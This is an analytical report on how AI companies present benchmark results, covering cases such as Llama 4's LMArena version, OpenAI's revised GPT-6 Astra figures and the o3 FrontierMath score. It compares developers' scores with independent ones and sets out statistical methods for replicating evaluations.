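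When Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also gave the rivals their worst instructions, every model could reach first place, including the one that normally came last. This couldn't happen on a real leaderboard, where each developer controls only its own instructions, but a company that writes its own comparison table controls the instructions for every model. They also found that most models' published scores were above the median of the scores each model got across its set of instructions. Some published scores were unusually low, though, so the developers hadn't consistently searched for the best wording. The models were also far smaller than those in release announcements, and large models may be less sensitive to wording.

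### Llama 4 and its experimental version

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Its announcement, as quoted on the blog thezvi, praised the model's ratio of performance to cost and cited the rating of 1417 that "an experimental chat version" received on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. The announcement therefore combined the released model's cost with a different model's rating.

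Meta described the experimental version in fine print as "optimized for conversationality", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Two days after the release, LMArena objected that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) notes that the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

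LMArena then tested the version that people could download. A post quoted in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

Meta had a partial defense. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta said it was using the experimental model to explore chat optimisation and had never hidden it. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the tested model had "Experimental" in its name. But a careful reader could learn from the name only that the two versions differed, not how much lower the public version would rank.

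People also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions, which would have been a more serious offense. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied it. Forlini reports that Meta also denied artificially boosting its scores with an internal version, and that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. LeCun was well placed to know, but his remark doesn't settle whether Meta did more than test a version that the public couldn't get, which is all that the evidence from LMArena shows.

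OpenAI makes a milder substitution in its GPT-6 Astra table. On two tests, the scores listed for Claude Fable are from Claude Mythos, which OpenAI describes in a note as Fable with fewer safeguards. This probably raises the rival's scores, because a model with fewer safeguards refuses fewer tasks. But a customer who buys Fable may not get the performance in the table.

### Whose scores for the rivals?

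A developer can copy a rival's score from the rival's announcement or a leaderboard, or it can run the evaluation on the rival's model. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examines which of these methods developers used in 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. Türkoğlu chose the reports at random from 64 that met the study's criteria, spreading them across the years 2020 to 2026.

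In 22 of the 40 reports, the developer took some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. In eight, the developer reran all the rival models under one setup. In the remaining ten, it was unclear whether the developer had copied any scores. Practice may be improving, since developers reran all the rivals in four of the ten reports from 2025 and in four of the 30 from other years, but those numbers are small. Only eight reports included any third-party evaluation.

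These counts are uncertain because AI models made the judgments and no person has checked them. Two models read the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two disagreed about copying in roughly seven of the 40 reports. A program checked that their quotations were genuine. The sample contains only downloadable models with a published paper, so the proportions may differ for companies like Anthropic.

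Copying a rival's published score can be fair to the rival, which probably published its best result under settings that suited its model. But readers can't tell how much of a gap between models comes from the settings. Türkoğlu recommends that developers rerun rival models under one setup and mark any copied scores. A rerun removes differences in settings, though the developer may still choose settings that suit its own model best. Publishing the rival's own figure next to the rerun would be more informative, because a large difference between the two would show readers that the settings matter.

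OpenAI got the Claude scores in its GPT-6 Astra table in several ways. For HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, it ran the Claude models itself and had GPT-5.4 grade the answers. When Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked a question, OpenAI used Claude Opus 5 instead. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it used a Claude score that the benchmark's creators had obtained. The Claude scores on BenchCAD reflect three changes to the test that Anthropic had described in its own system card. OpenAI discloses all this in notes below the table, but someone who reads only the numbers would assume that every model was tested under the same conditions.

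### The changing figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra announcement shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, then took it down and had it back up with different figures by about 5:20 p.m. Forlini reconstructed the changes for Fortune from copies in an internet archive. In the table, the first column of figures comes from the original version, the second from the revised version, and the last from a later copy.

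| Test | Model | Original | Revised | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination benchmark (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| OpenAI's own version of ExploitBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
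| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |

Some of the revisions made Astra look better. Its lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics grew from about 10 points to about 20, and its hallucination rate (how often it makes false statements) halved. Hardly anyone had been able to open the original page, so most people who read the announcement that evening saw the revised figures.

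Other revisions helped competitors or made Astra's progress look smaller. Both Claude models' scores rose on HealthBench Professional. The revised score for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was higher on the cybersecurity test, so Astra's 39.0% was about 3.4 times that score instead of seven times.

The later column makes deliberate boosting look less likely, because OpenAI had by then reversed the changes to the mathematics and hallucination scores. The only revisions in the table that it kept were the gains for the two Claude models and 0.2 points for Astra in coding. But fewer people see a correction than a launch.

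OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its "best estimate of available model performance". Different research teams calculate the scores and send them to a central team, which is another possible source of error. OpenAI's explanation fits the small changes well, but it fits less well with the change in Fable 5.1's mathematics score, which fell by ten points, rose to 83% by the time Fortune published its report on September 4, and later returned to 87.8%.

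That test appears to be very small, which helps explain the size of the jumps. Every score in the FrontierMath rows is within a tenth of a percentage point of a whole number of problems out of 41. If there were 41 problems, Fable 5.1 went from 36 correct to 32, then 34, then 36 again. OpenAI has not explained these changes. The Japanese version of the announcement also lists another model, Claude Fable 5, at 90.2% instead of the 87.8% in the English version, which would be a difference of one problem.

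OpenAI gave two explanations for the gap between the 11.5% and 5.5% scores on the cybersecurity test. It said that the 11.5% came from an effort level that wasn't on sale. In a note to the later announcement, it also attributed the 5.5% to a limit of 300 turns, which customers using the highest setting wouldn't face. Both could be true, but the first suggests ignoring the 11.5%, while the second suggests that the 5.5% is too low.

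Before the launch, OpenAI also changed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 98.6%, in a draft sent to journalists, to 99.9% on the published page. The benchmark's organisers got the same two scores at the "max" and "high" effort levels with OpenAI's memory features switched on. OpenAI may therefore have replaced the score at one level with the best score at any level, which is the rule it states below the table.

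Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Fortune that late changes are normal because the model version, settings, harness and grading are typically all still changing in the last days before a launch. He is probably right, and that is a good reason to expect errors in launch-day figures. But his explanation doesn't account for why readers had to learn about the changes from an internet archive.

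Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were more critical. They said a company can rerun evaluations under different conditions very quickly and that better numbers help its marketing. They also complained that the system card has "barely any details" about the hallucination test and doesn't give the number of items. With 200 items, the drop from 4.2% to 2% would be about four answers and could easily be noise, but with 2,000 it would be about 44 answers and would need another explanation.

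### Would naming, publishing or logging help?

Before testing a finished model, a developer could publish a list of the benchmarks it plans to use, along with the harness, the effort level, the number of runs and the rivals it plans to include. Medical researchers do much the same when they register a trial before starting it. The developer could still add other results later, as long as it labeled them as additions.

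Registering benchmarks in advance would make it harder for a developer to drop a bad result quietly, but the developer could still test its model in private first and then register the benchmarks on which it did well. Some changes to the list would also be sensible, for instance if a third of a benchmark's tasks turned out to be broken. A lighter version may be more realistic, in which each announcement repeats the benchmarks from the previous one and gives a reason for any that are missing. Readers can already do part of this by comparing a company's last two announcements.

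Publishing all the runs addresses the best-of-five problem. If five runs scored 70%, 71%, 71%, 72% and 74%, a company that publishes all of them can still point to the 74%, but readers will see that the average is 71.6%. This takes almost no extra work because the results already exist. It is harder to agree on what counts as a run, because developers test unfinished versions all the time and some runs crash halfway. A workable rule would require developers to publish every completed run of the released version under the final settings, along with the number of runs that failed. Outsiders would still have to trust that the list was complete.

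Neither remedy would have done much about the GPT-6 Astra revisions, which replaced figures that were already public. For those, a company needs a log that gives the old figure, the new one, the date and the reason. Chen told Fortune that he would like companies to adopt a norm of this kind. A log is the easiest of the three remedies to start, since it requires no extra testing or agreement with competitors, and it also makes honest corrections look less suspicious.

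OpenAI already keeps a log for its longer document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In an entry dated September 22, the company reported that it had revised Astra's HealthBench scores because of a misconfiguration in the earlier tests. The entry doesn't include the old scores or describe the misconfiguration, so readers can't work out how much the scores changed. The card now lists Astra's HealthBench Professional score as 64.7, but the later copy of the announcement, which has no log, still lists it as 63.4.

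## Comparing developers' scores with independent ones

Readers can't see the runs a developer left out, but they can check whether an outside body got the same score for the same model. Two collections of such comparisons seem to conflict. Developers' scores were about the same as the independent ones in one collection and five percentage points higher on average in the other.

### Eight models on one exam

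Epoch AI compared developers' published scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, the exam of 198 science questions, using one model from each of eight developers. For each developer, it chose the best model that had both scores. The gap in the table is the published score minus Epoch AI's score.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
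| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI tested whether each gap was larger than chance would explain, and none was. It concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

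But eight separate tests can easily miss a bias that the developers share. Each test has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so it can detect only gaps larger than about 4 to 6 points. If every developer had added three points to its score, most of the tests would probably not have detected it.

Averaging the gaps is more sensitive. Mistral has to be left out, because it didn't publish a GPQA score for this model and Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven gaps average 1.1 points, and the standard error of that average is

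√(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²) / 7

or about 1.0 point. The 95% range runs from −0.9 to 3.1 points, so developers may have no bias on this exam or a small upward one. A bias of five points is very unlikely.

This calculation, like Epoch AI's own test, treats the developer's score as exact, although chance affected the developer's runs too. If the developers' scores are as uncertain as Epoch AI's, the range widens to between −1.7 and 4.0 points, which still excludes five points.

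There is also reason to think the range should be narrower. Epoch AI's standard errors are about the size that luck in choosing 198 questions would produce. For Claude Opus 4.1, the simple formula gives 3.1 points and Epoch AI gives 3.2. But the developers and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions, so this luck raises or lowers both scores together and can't create a gap between them. The seven gaps have a standard deviation of only 1.0 point, much less than errors of 2 or 3 points would produce. Calculating from that spread instead gives a 95% range of 0.2 to 2.1 points.

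Developers' own scores are therefore most likely biased upward by about one point, or two questions, though this estimate rests on only seven models. A developer could gain that much just by publishing the best of two or three runs.

### 194 pairs on 15 benchmarks

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), is a much broader comparison. Sam Donahue, a SPAR fellow, matched 194 pairs of scores on 15 benchmarks, each with a developer's score and an independent score for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% range of 3.5 to 6.6.

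Donahue found no significant difference between US and Chinese developers. The project's front page gives a p-value of 0.29, while *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives 0.13. The two pages also give different numbers of models and benchmarks, so they may describe different versions of the analysis. Both p-values are too high to show that one country's developers exaggerate more, but they don't show that the two groups are equally accurate.

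Both this result and Epoch AI's can be true, because the gap may be small on GPQA Diamond and large elsewhere. The one example in SPAR's *How We Built This* fits that explanation. The developer of the model MiMo-V2-Flash reported 83.7% on GPQA Diamond, and Artificial Analysis measured 83.5%. SPAR calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the average bias, but the average is 25 times larger.

The individual gaps must vary widely. If Donahue calculated the 95% range as though the pairs were independent, its width implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. Many of the developers' scores were probably lower than the independent ones, while some were higher by 15 points or more. A buyer therefore can't correct a published score by subtracting five points. SPAR describes the distribution as skewed to the right, so a few very large gaps may have pulled the average up.

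### What a five-point gap might mean

Some of the gap may come from differences in settings. SPAR checked whether the two scores in a pair came from the same model version, benchmark version and setup. When nobody had recorded the setup, an AI model judged whether the two setups matched.

That judgment was probably often a guess. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a database of about 102,000 published results and checked each for the basic settings needed to repeat it, such as the temperature and maximum answer length. The database had both a developer's result and an independent one for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of these settings, and the independent entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

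One missing setting can change a score by as much as Donahue's average. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the Chinese model on three sets of mathematics problems. It used a prompt supplied by the developer, Z.ai, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without that prompt, the model's scores were 5–10% lower. Z.ai's score would have looked exaggerated to an outsider who didn't know about the prompt, even though it was repeatable with it.

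The matching may have introduced errors. The same model often has different names in different sources, so Donahue used AI models to group the names and only one, Gemini 3 Flash, to verify the pairs. If it paired a developer's score for the high-effort version of a model with an independent score for a low-effort version, the developer would appear to have exaggerated. Donahue's own audit lists 27 problems with the method, including a bias toward reasoning versions of models and arbitrary cut-offs for extreme gaps. Donahue deserves credit for disclosing these problems on the project's website, but the estimate comes from one fellow's project and needs confirmation.

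Developers' own scores are probably higher than independent ones, but it is less certain by how much. Developers choose settings that suit their own models and often publish the best result, and both habits raise the score even if nobody reports a false number. Independent evaluators usually give every model the same setup.

### How often scores disagree

Readers can rarely compare developers' scores with independent ones. Reuel and colleagues' database has 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, and for 98.2% of them only one party had reported a score.

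When more than one organisation reported a score for the same measure, the scores often disagreed. Reuel and colleagues found 181 such cases, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them (51.9%). They also found that 7.2% of all combinations reported by multiple parties crossed the same threshold. The 51.9% is more relevant here because it covers only cases with separate organisations, but it is based on only 181 cases.

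The count of disagreements doesn't measure how often developers exaggerate, because it doesn't show which organisation had the higher score and its threshold ignores chance. On a mathematics test with 30 problems, two extra correct answers raise a score by 6.7 points, so two honest runs of the same model could easily count as a disagreement.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known disagreement began in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath. According to Fortune (2025), models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had solved less than 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3. It scored about 10%, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025).

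One reason a developer's score can differ from an independent one is that the two scores came from different models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports OpenAI's confirmation that the released o3 wasn't the model previewed in December. OpenAI had adapted the released model for chat and other products, and offered customers less computation than the preview had used. On ARC-AGI-1's puzzles, the preview scored 76% with limited computation and 88% with more, while the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. The preview had also trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, so computation may not explain the whole drop.

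Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computation, and that the two scores came from different sets of problems, 180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch AI's. The difference in problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A model that solved 25% of the 180 would have solved 45. If all 180 were in the larger set and the model solved none of the others, it would still have scored about 15%.

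Epoch AI's limit on how much text a model could read and write on each problem may have lowered o3's score of 10% in April. Epoch AI raised that limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly reaching it.

OpenAI's announcement also included a lower score of 10% or less, which was consistent with what Epoch AI later found. The evidence therefore doesn't show that OpenAI invented the 25%. But most people remembered the higher figure, and customers had no obvious way to get that performance from the model they could use.

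### When the independent score is wrong

The o3 case shows why an independent score shouldn't automatically count as the true one. Outside evaluators also have less control over the systems they test. When Epoch AI ran Grok 4 on FrontierMath's hardest tier, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and it generally counted those as wrong. This probably made little difference to Grok 4, which solved only one problem. The same errors would have lowered the score of a model able to solve half the problems by about eight percentage points.

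ARC Prize ran o3 at high effort on 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and got answers to only 37. The model got 82% of those right, but easier tasks tended to finish first. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have lowered the score to 30%. ARC Prize was right to leave both scores off its leaderboard, because neither would have been a fair comparison with other models.

Independent evaluators also sometimes depend on developers for money or permission. xAI paid Epoch AI for the Grok 4 evaluation, although Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control. Epoch AI admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement in FrontierMath. Readers should know who paid for a test, although neither fact shows that a score was wrong.

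### What a matching score proves

Suppose a developer and an outsider run the same model on the same public tasks. Each score can be broken into parts:

- developer's score = *a* + *t* + *c* + *k* + *d*
- outsider's score = *a* + *t* + *c* + *k* + *o*

Here *a* is how well the model does on this kind of task in general, *t* is luck in the choice of tasks, *c* is the effect of contamination, and *k* is the effect of errors in the answer key. The last term, *d* or *o*, covers everything particular to one party's test, such as its settings, luck in its runs and any mistakes in reporting. Subtracting one score from the other leaves only *d* − *o*.

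A match is therefore good evidence that the developer didn't invent the number, rely on settings that nobody else can use, or pick an unusually lucky run. But *t*, *c* and *k* cancel out in the comparison, so the two scores would still match if the model had memorized half the test.

FrontierMath is an example of how large *k* can be. In June 2026, Epoch AI fixed or removed 42% of its problems because of errors. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists 123 corrected problems and five removed ones in the main set alone. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models similar. The earlier disagreement between OpenAI's score of 25% and Epoch AI's 10% was therefore about a test that understated what models could do, and the test would have had that problem even if the two scores had agreed.

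Whether an independent score matches the developer's can also depend on which settings the outside tester chose. Forlini reports that OpenAI cited ARC Prize's 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra to support its own figure on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize got that score only in the harness with OpenAI's memory features.

Even when an independent evaluator reproduces a developer's score, tests that the developer didn't choose can reveal things about the model that the score doesn't show. CAISI (2026) reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly to check that it was running the model correctly. It then tried other benchmarks, including PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model had roughly caught up with Claude Opus 4.6, and the table compares the two.

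| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32%, estimated from some of the tasks | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% |

DeepSeek's model appeared to be about two months behind the leading US models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, but it was about eight months behind on CAISI's full set. CAISI had committed to its set before seeing the results.

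The difference could come from contamination or from DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks. The model may also be better at exam questions than at long tasks on a computer. CAISI gave every model the same simple harness on those tasks, and it may have suited DeepSeek's model less than others.

CAISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2. It reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and on a mathematics competition. Z.ai had also said that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, a gap of more than three standard errors. These two reports cover only Chinese developers' claims, so they can't show whether American developers' claims are more reliable.

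### From exams to professional work

The close agreement between developers' and independent scores on GPQA Diamond is weak evidence about scores for professional work, because the two can differ much more on professional tasks than on a multiple-choice exam. On Agents' Last Exam, changing the harness alone moved scores by 6 to 16 points.

Outsiders also have less information. In Reuel and colleagues' database, every result on an agent benchmark lacked a description of the evaluation plan and its limits. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

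Scores from human graders, unlike exam scores, can also differ because one panel calls more ties than another. Suppose a developer's panel prefers the model's work in 50% of comparisons, prefers the human's in 30% and calls 20% ties. If ties count as successes, the model scores 70%. An independent panel judging the same work is less willing to call ties, so it calls only 10% ties and splits the other 10% evenly between the model and the human, which gives the model 65%. The two scores differ by five points, as much as Donahue's average pair, even though the model's work was the same and both companies counted the verdicts correctly.

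## Replicating a result independently

Two careful grading panels can score the same work five points apart, so anyone replicating a broad evaluation first has to decide which parts to repeat. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking clearly won 49.8% of its GDPval comparisons with human experts. To check that figure, an outsider could have new people grade the same answers, run the model on the same tasks again, or write new tasks for the same 44 occupations.

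### What each approach can settle

Regrading the stored answers takes the least work, since nobody has to run the model. An outsider needs the files the model produced, the human experts' files and the original verdicts. If a new panel also gets about 50%, OpenAI's graders probably weren't unusually generous, and nobody made a serious mistake in adding up their verdicts. But the answers could still have come from a lucky run, or from settings that customers can't use.

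Rerunning the same tasks settles those two doubts, but not whether the model had been trained on them or whether they happened to suit it. New tasks can mostly settle those questions too, although a model trained on very similar tasks would still have some advantage. The table shows which doubts each approach can settle.

| Doubt about the score | Regrade the answers | Run the same tasks again | Write new tasks |
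|---|---|---|---|
| The graders were too generous | Yes | Yes, with new graders | Yes, with new graders |
| The run was lucky | No | Yes | Yes |
| Customers can't use the same settings | No | Yes | Yes |
| The tasks happened to suit the model | No | No | Yes |
| The model had seen the tasks | No | No | Mostly |

Testing on new tasks settles the most doubts, but a disappointing result is hard to interpret. If the model wins only 42% of comparisons, down from the developer's 50%, the new tasks may be harder, the new graders may be stricter, or the model may have seen the old tasks. The outsider can separate some of these explanations by mixing the model's old answers in with the new ones the panel grades. If the old answers now win 45%, the graders account for about five points of the eight-point drop, and something else, such as the tasks or the settings, accounts for the other three.

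### Deciding in advance what counts as a match

The outsider should start by writing down the whole claim, including the details that a headline omits. Here the claim might be that professionals from 44 occupations, who don't know which work is which, prefer the work of GPT-5.2 Thinking, run at a named effort level, in 49.8% of comparisons, with ties not counted as wins. The outsider should then write down how far the new result can differ and still count as a replication, for example five points. Without a set limit, OpenAI's supporters could call a result of 46% a successful replication while its critics call it a failed one.

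A small test can easily look like a successful replication. Suppose the outsider tries 220 new tasks and gets 46%. The 95% range runs from about 39% to 53%, which includes both OpenAI's figure and 40%. A better rule is that the replication succeeds if the whole range lies within five points of the claim, fails if the whole range lies more than five points away, and is otherwise inconclusive. The 46% result is inconclusive by this rule.

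The outsider should also state in the plan how they will treat crashed runs and refused tasks. Publishing the plan before the first run prevents them from adjusting the rules to suit the result, which both AI companies and their critics may be tempted to do.

### The record, and what companies leave out of it

To repeat a test, an outsider needs a full record of how the developer ran it. STREAM, one of several templates researchers have proposed for such records, is a 2025 checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria, of which at most 23 apply to any one test, since some are for human graders and others for AI graders. A developer that meets every criterion that applies states the exact model version, the number of questions, the instructions and tools, the number of runs, who the graders were and how often they agreed.

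Evaluation Cards, the template from Reuel and colleagues, covers any subject. Software fills in its 28 fields from public sources, so developers don't have to complete another form, and readers can see which fields are empty. The template also traces each score to a particular benchmark, subset and scoring rule. That would help with GDPval, where a score could be based on 220 tasks or 1,320 and could include or exclude ties.

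STREAM is the better guide to a test with human graders, because it covers their background and agreement in detail. Evaluation Cards is better for finding which settings are missing across thousands of results. Neither is enough for regrading. A new panel needs all of the model's files, and STREAM requires only one example question with its answer. CAISI also published a first draft of US government guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026, but companies don't have to follow it.

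Most public results fall far short of these templates. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results in their database lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, and none linked to a plan published in advance. Some settings may be missing because the software failed to collect them, so these figures probably overstate how much developers left out.

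Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, checked three companies' reports by hand against the STREAM criteria, which all three had helped to write. The reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

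None of the three reports contained an example question, a full account of the instructions and tools, or a statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusions. Other gaps varied by company. All three used versions of the same virology test, for which Google gave error ranges but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no error ranges.

The virology test also shows how a replication can fail even when nobody has made a mistake. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. An outsider who ran the recommended version and knew only OpenAI's 59% figure for o3 would have thought that OpenAI had exaggerated by 15 points. They would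 also have seen an improvement from o1 to o3 that did not appear on OpenAI's version.

These reports are now well over a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. They also acknowledge that companies may have good reasons to keep details of biological weapons tests secret, and suggest that these companies share the details with an outside body, which can then confirm publicly that they followed good practice. Secrecy is harder to justify for tests of ordinary work, such as writing a nursing care plan.

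### Getting the tasks, the model and the graders

An outsider can rerun GDPval's 220 public tasks without OpenAI's permission, but needs its help to try the other 1,100.

Even public tasks may need repairs. Artificial Analysis found that some of GDPval's Microsoft Office files wouldn't open in LibreOffice, the free office software it uses, so it added missing technical information to those files without changing their contents or layout. Repairs like these are harmless if the outsider lists them, but an unlisted repair could make the outsider's tasks differ from the originals without anyone noticing.

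A replication also has to use the same version of the model at the same effort level, and product names are a poor guide to either. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600 and an October version, with "1017" added to its name, a rating of 1746. On the usual rating scale, the October version should win about 70% of comparisons between the two. Claude Fable 5.2 has a rating of 1830 at its "max" effort setting and 1753 at the setting below. If the developer has withdrawn the version it tested, nobody outside the company can rerun the result, so there is good reason to replicate soon after launch.

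Graders are the hardest part to get. A new panel needs at least two people from each of the 44 occupations, so that their grades can be compared. They should have similar experience to OpenAI's graders and receive the same instructions. The outsider should also ask them afterwards whether they could tell which work was the model's, since GDPval's graders may have recognised some models by their style.

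A trial on a few tasks before the full run will show whether the harness can open the files and save the model's work. The outsider should then keep every answer, including the failed ones, and compare the results task by task as well as on average. Two averages can match even if the model did better in law and worse in nursing the second time.

Finally, the outsider should publish the model's files and every verdict, except where the tasks are private. Others can then regrade the work instead of trusting the outsider's honesty and competence.

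### What Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval can show

Artificial Analysis already runs the 220 public tasks on models from many companies. Each model attempts every task once in Stirrup, the firm's open-source harness, with web search, a tool for running code and up to 250 turns. An AI judge then compares two models' work on the same task, with the models' names hidden. The firm draws the judge from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 for most comparisons, but uses Gemini for tasks with audio or video. It turns the verdicts into ratings, counting a tie as half a win for each model.

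This is valuable evidence because the developers don't control it. Every model runs in the same harness, the method is public, and using judges from three companies limits the effect of any judge favoring its own company's models. None of the 15 highest-rated entries is an OpenAI model, although OpenAI wrote the tasks. Readers couldn't have learned this from OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra, which left GDPval out. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each score has an error range of at least 25 points either way, so the scores don't show which of the three models is best.

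However, these ratings can't confirm or refute OpenAI's win rate, because the judges only compare models with each other and never see a human expert's work. Adding 500 points to every model's rating wouldn't change any predicted result, so Artificial Analysis has to fix the scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600.

If the human experts' files would earn a rating of 1500 on this scale, Claude Opus 5.5 should win about 89% of comparisons with them by the usual formula. If they would earn 2000, it should win about 32%. Nothing that Artificial Analysis has published about the model rules out either rating.

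Among the smaller differences, OpenAI ran each model three times on every task, chose its own tools and paid professionals to grade the work. For two other benchmarks, Artificial Analysis warns readers not to compare its scores directly with the owners'. For Surge AI's set of questions about long PDF documents, it converts the documents to text and uses a different AI judge. For the benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, it treats a file with a slightly wrong name as missing, while Harvey accepts near matches.

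Artificial Analysis could get much closer to a replication by entering the human experts' files as one more competitor. That would give each model an estimated win rate against people, although AI judges would still decide the comparisons. Professionals could then judge a random sample of the same comparisons to show whether the AI judges favor the models. Finally, Artificial Analysis could run the model again with OpenAI's tools and effort level. If the score matched OpenAI's in that run but not in Stirrup, the harness would probably explain the difference.

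### How many tasks it takes

Suppose a model's true win rate is five points away from the claimed 50%. An outsider wants an 80% chance of detecting this, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the claim is true. The number of new tasks required is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 784

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The two 0.5s are the chances of winning and not winning, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. The next table shows what differences can be detected with other numbers of tasks.

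| New tasks | Chance of detecting a 5-point difference | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 220 | 32% | 9.4 points |
| 780 | 80% | 5.0 points |
| 1,100 | 91% | 4.2 points |
| 1,320 | 95% | 3.9 points |

A replication on a test set as small as GDPval's public one would fail to detect a score exaggerated by five points about two times in three. OpenAI's 1,100 unpublished tasks would be enough to detect it, but they couldn't be used to check whether OpenAI's own models had seen the test.

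Confirming a claim takes slightly more tasks than detecting that it is wrong. If the true win rate is 50%, as claimed, an outsider needs about 860 tasks for an 80% chance of showing that it lies within five points of the claim. This figure uses the common standard for such tests, which requires the whole 90% confidence interval to fall within that margin.

These calculations treat the 50% as a fixed claim about the model. It is harder to show that OpenAI's measurement was wrong, because it used only 220 tasks. Suppose contamination had raised the model's score on those tasks by five points. Even an outsider with unlimited new tasks would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it, since luck in OpenAI's choice of tasks could explain a gap of that size. Rerunning the same 220 tasks removes that source of luck but can't reveal contamination.

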